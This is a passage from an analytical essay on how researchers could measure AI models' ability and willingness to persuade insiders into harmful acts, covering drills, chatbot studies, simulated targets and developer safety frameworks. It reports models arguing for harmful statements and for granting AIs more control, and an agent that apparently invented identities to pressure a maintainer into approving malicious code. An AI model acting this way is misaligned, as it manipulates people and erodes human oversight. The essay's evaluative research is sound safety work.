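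Comparing two persuaders is even harder. If a human got 1 person in 10,000 to comply and an AI got 2, a study would need about 235,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Experiments can therefore compare persuaders on fairly common acts, but not on acts this rare.

The 3/*n* rule also applies only if the people tested resemble the people an attacker would approach, and if the persuader tries as hard as an attacker would. Even 30,000 refusals to a clumsy stranger would be weak evidence of what people would do for a friend of six months.

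### Security drills at work

A workplace drill has the advantage of testing real insiders. Staff would agree in advance that a tester might ask them, during the coming year, to do something that seemed serious but was harmless. An observer could stand by to prevent real harm, as in Hofling's experiment with nurses. A power plant could instead use a training simulator or a disconnected panel.

Drills work best for measuring deception. They can show how often an operator follows a false instruction, how often she reports it, and whether a second person checks it independently. They are much less suitable for measuring conversion, because a tester who befriended an operator and turned her against her employer could do her lasting harm, even if the final request was harmless.

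Asking for consent also affects the results, because people who expect a test are more careful and the most careless may not volunteer. MITRE reduced this caution by telling participants that the study was over, but that meant deceiving them. Employees may also find it hard to refuse when their boss asks for volunteers, so the employer should see only totals.

At 40 operators per site, getting 3,000 refusals would take at least 75 waterworks. A regulator could organise that, but a single employer couldn't.

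### People who already trust a chatbot

Researchers could spend a year following 10,000 people who already use companion chatbots, with their permission, and record what the chatbots suggested and what the people did. This would avoid spending a year making someone attached to a chatbot in order to exploit the attachment, which would be wrong. Unlike the lawsuits, the study would include people who ignored a dangerous suggestion. Akbulut and colleagues list companionship and romance among the settings where manipulation still needs testing.

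A study like this could show whether a chatbot's influence grows over months. But it would have trouble separating cause from effect, because someone in distress may both talk to a chatbot more and act more rashly. The company could help by switching off the chatbot's memory for a randomly chosen group of users who had agreed to this.

Researchers would also have to step in if they saw a user preparing to hurt someone, so they would not find out whether the user would have done it.

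### Fraud victims who refused

Callers in Russia have already asked people to set fires, which researchers can't do. Nobody knows how many people refused, but researchers could look for some of them and compare them with the people who set fires.

Suppose researchers interviewed 100 victims who set fires and 100 who refused, and found that 60 of the arsonists but only 20 of the refusers had told nobody about the calls. The odds of having told nobody would be six times as high among the arsonists, which would suggest that isolation matters. But the study wouldn't show what share of people comply, because the researchers chose to interview equal numbers of each group.

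Police and banks could estimate that share by asking everyone who reports this kind of fraud whether the caller wanted anything besides money. The estimate would leave out victims who never report the fraud, and some people would hide the truth. Records seized from a call centre would give a better estimate if they listed everyone the callers had asked. Phone records could help check the interviews, since people who refused may exaggerate how quickly they saw through the lie.

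This is the only substitute that involves real, serious acts, but the targets are fraud victims rather than screened employees, and the persuaders are human.

### AI models in place of people

Researchers can test extreme requests on simulated people without endangering anyone. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026), AI agents tried to make other AI agents more extreme. The targets became willing to give more time and money to a cause, and more willing to go to war. Their support for violent protest fell at first, but after about ten turns it was slightly higher than in a comparison group.

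Researchers can cheaply send 30,000 requests to a simulated person. But if it refused them all, the 3/*n* rule would give an upper limit on how often that AI model complies, not on how often people would. Simulated people can also change how the persuader behaves. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini used manipulative techniques more often with simulated participants than with real ones.

Automated tests also rank models differently. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) adapted nine published tests, most of which use an AI as the target, and ran them on the same 15 models. For the eight tests that gave consistent results, the average correlation between the rankings was only 0.25. In a test of persuading people to eat less meat, the rankings conflicted between two simulated targets. AI stand-ins may help researchers decide which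 models to test on people, but one such test is a poor basis for calling a model safe.

### What developers and regulators look for

Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that Google DeepMind had added "harmful manipulation" to the risks it tracks. Under the current version of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the critical level for this risk if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, in a way that could reasonably be expected to add to harm on a severe scale. The company calls this level exploratory and treats manipulation as misuse by people.

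The word "systematically" suggests an effect on many people. A model that had no effect on 9,999 people but persuaded one operator to disable a cooling system would probably not qualify, even though the damage could be severe.

The test of Gemini 3 Pro worked much like Akbulut and colleagues' policy experiments. The model had more influence than the information cards on most measures, but not significantly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google DeepMind concluded that it had not reached the critical level. Kowal and colleagues object that the odds of someone changing sides were more than twice as high with Gemini 3 Pro as with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that the test was too small to tell whether this was chance. They think the newer model probably was more persuasive. The result leans that way but is weak evidence for either conclusion.

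OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* originally tracked persuasion as a potentially severe risk. The April 2025 revision removed that category, and OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

The EU moved in the opposite direction. Under its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the most capable models commit to assessing harmful manipulation among other risks, as Dementaviciute and colleagues note. The EU's AI Act also bans certain manipulative techniques, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses manipulation alongside cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

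A commitment to assess manipulation is only as useful as the available tests. Among the five most advanced models that Dementaviciute and colleagues compared, the average correlation between the tests' rankings was 0.00. A developer could therefore make a model look more or less persuasive than its rivals by choosing which test to use.

### Trying to persuade and succeeding

FAR.AI avoids using human targets by measuring only whether a model tries to persuade. For *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), Kowal, Timm and colleagues wrote 600 statements, ranging from harmless opinions to calls for murder. They told each of ten models to persuade a simulated user who disagreed, and another AI judged whether each reply was an attempt to persuade. Its judgements matched those of human raters 84% of the time.

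Every model argued for the harmless statements. Claude 4 Opus argued for the clearly harmful ones about 30% of the time, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro usually did. By February 2026, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for harmful statements, but Gemini 3 Pro nearly always did. Its rate fell to about 25% when the researchers let it reason for longer.

The test includes a category more relevant to insiders, in which the model is asked to argue for weakening human control. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (2025) gives the example of telling a user to grant an AI full access to a computer system. Even GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, which had apparently learned not to argue for murder, refused such requests only 15–20% of the time.

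A model's willingness to manipulate people is separate from its ability to persuade them. In one of Dementaviciute and colleagues' tests, models had to argue for a false claim. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64% of its replies, which lowered its score. When it did argue for the claim, it convinced the simulated reader 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. A low score on a manipulation test may reflect good safeguards rather than weak ability, in which case someone who removed the safeguards would have a persuasive model. FAR.AI showed that safeguards can be easy to remove when it retrained GPT-4o to refuse almost nothing.

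A model that refuses to manipulate people on request might still do it for its own purposes. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) looked for unprompted attempts by one small model and found none on clearly harmful topics. But in August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had tried to insert malicious code into a real software project during a cybersecurity test. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the agent invented online identities and used them to pressure the person in charge to approve the code, but that person refused. FAR.AI's method would count this as an attempt but wouldn't measure whether it worked.

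### Observations that would settle the disputes

| Disputed point | Evidence for "no" | Evidence for "yes" | Can researchers get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI clearly beat trained humans at getting people to act against their own interests? | The AI's lead disappears as requests become more costly | The lead remains for acts that people had said they would refuse | Yes, for harmless acts |
| Does knowing one person well help much? | A plan written for someone else works equally well | The person's own plan works far better | Yes, for harmless acts |
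| Can long contact make unwilling people willing? | Only those who were willing at the start ever agree | Many who refused at first agree months later | Partly, from long studies with harmless requests |
| Would enough trusting insiders comply for a search of one site to work? | At most 1 in 100,000 would | About 1 in 100 would | Not for sabotage. Drills can measure only harmless rule-breaking |
| Does a second person reliably stop a false instruction? | The second person usually goes along | The second person usually checks and refuses | Yes, in drills |

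If 300 insiders in a drill all refused to break a harmless but important rule, that would rule out a compliance rate above 1 in 100 for that request. Showing that the rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 refusals.
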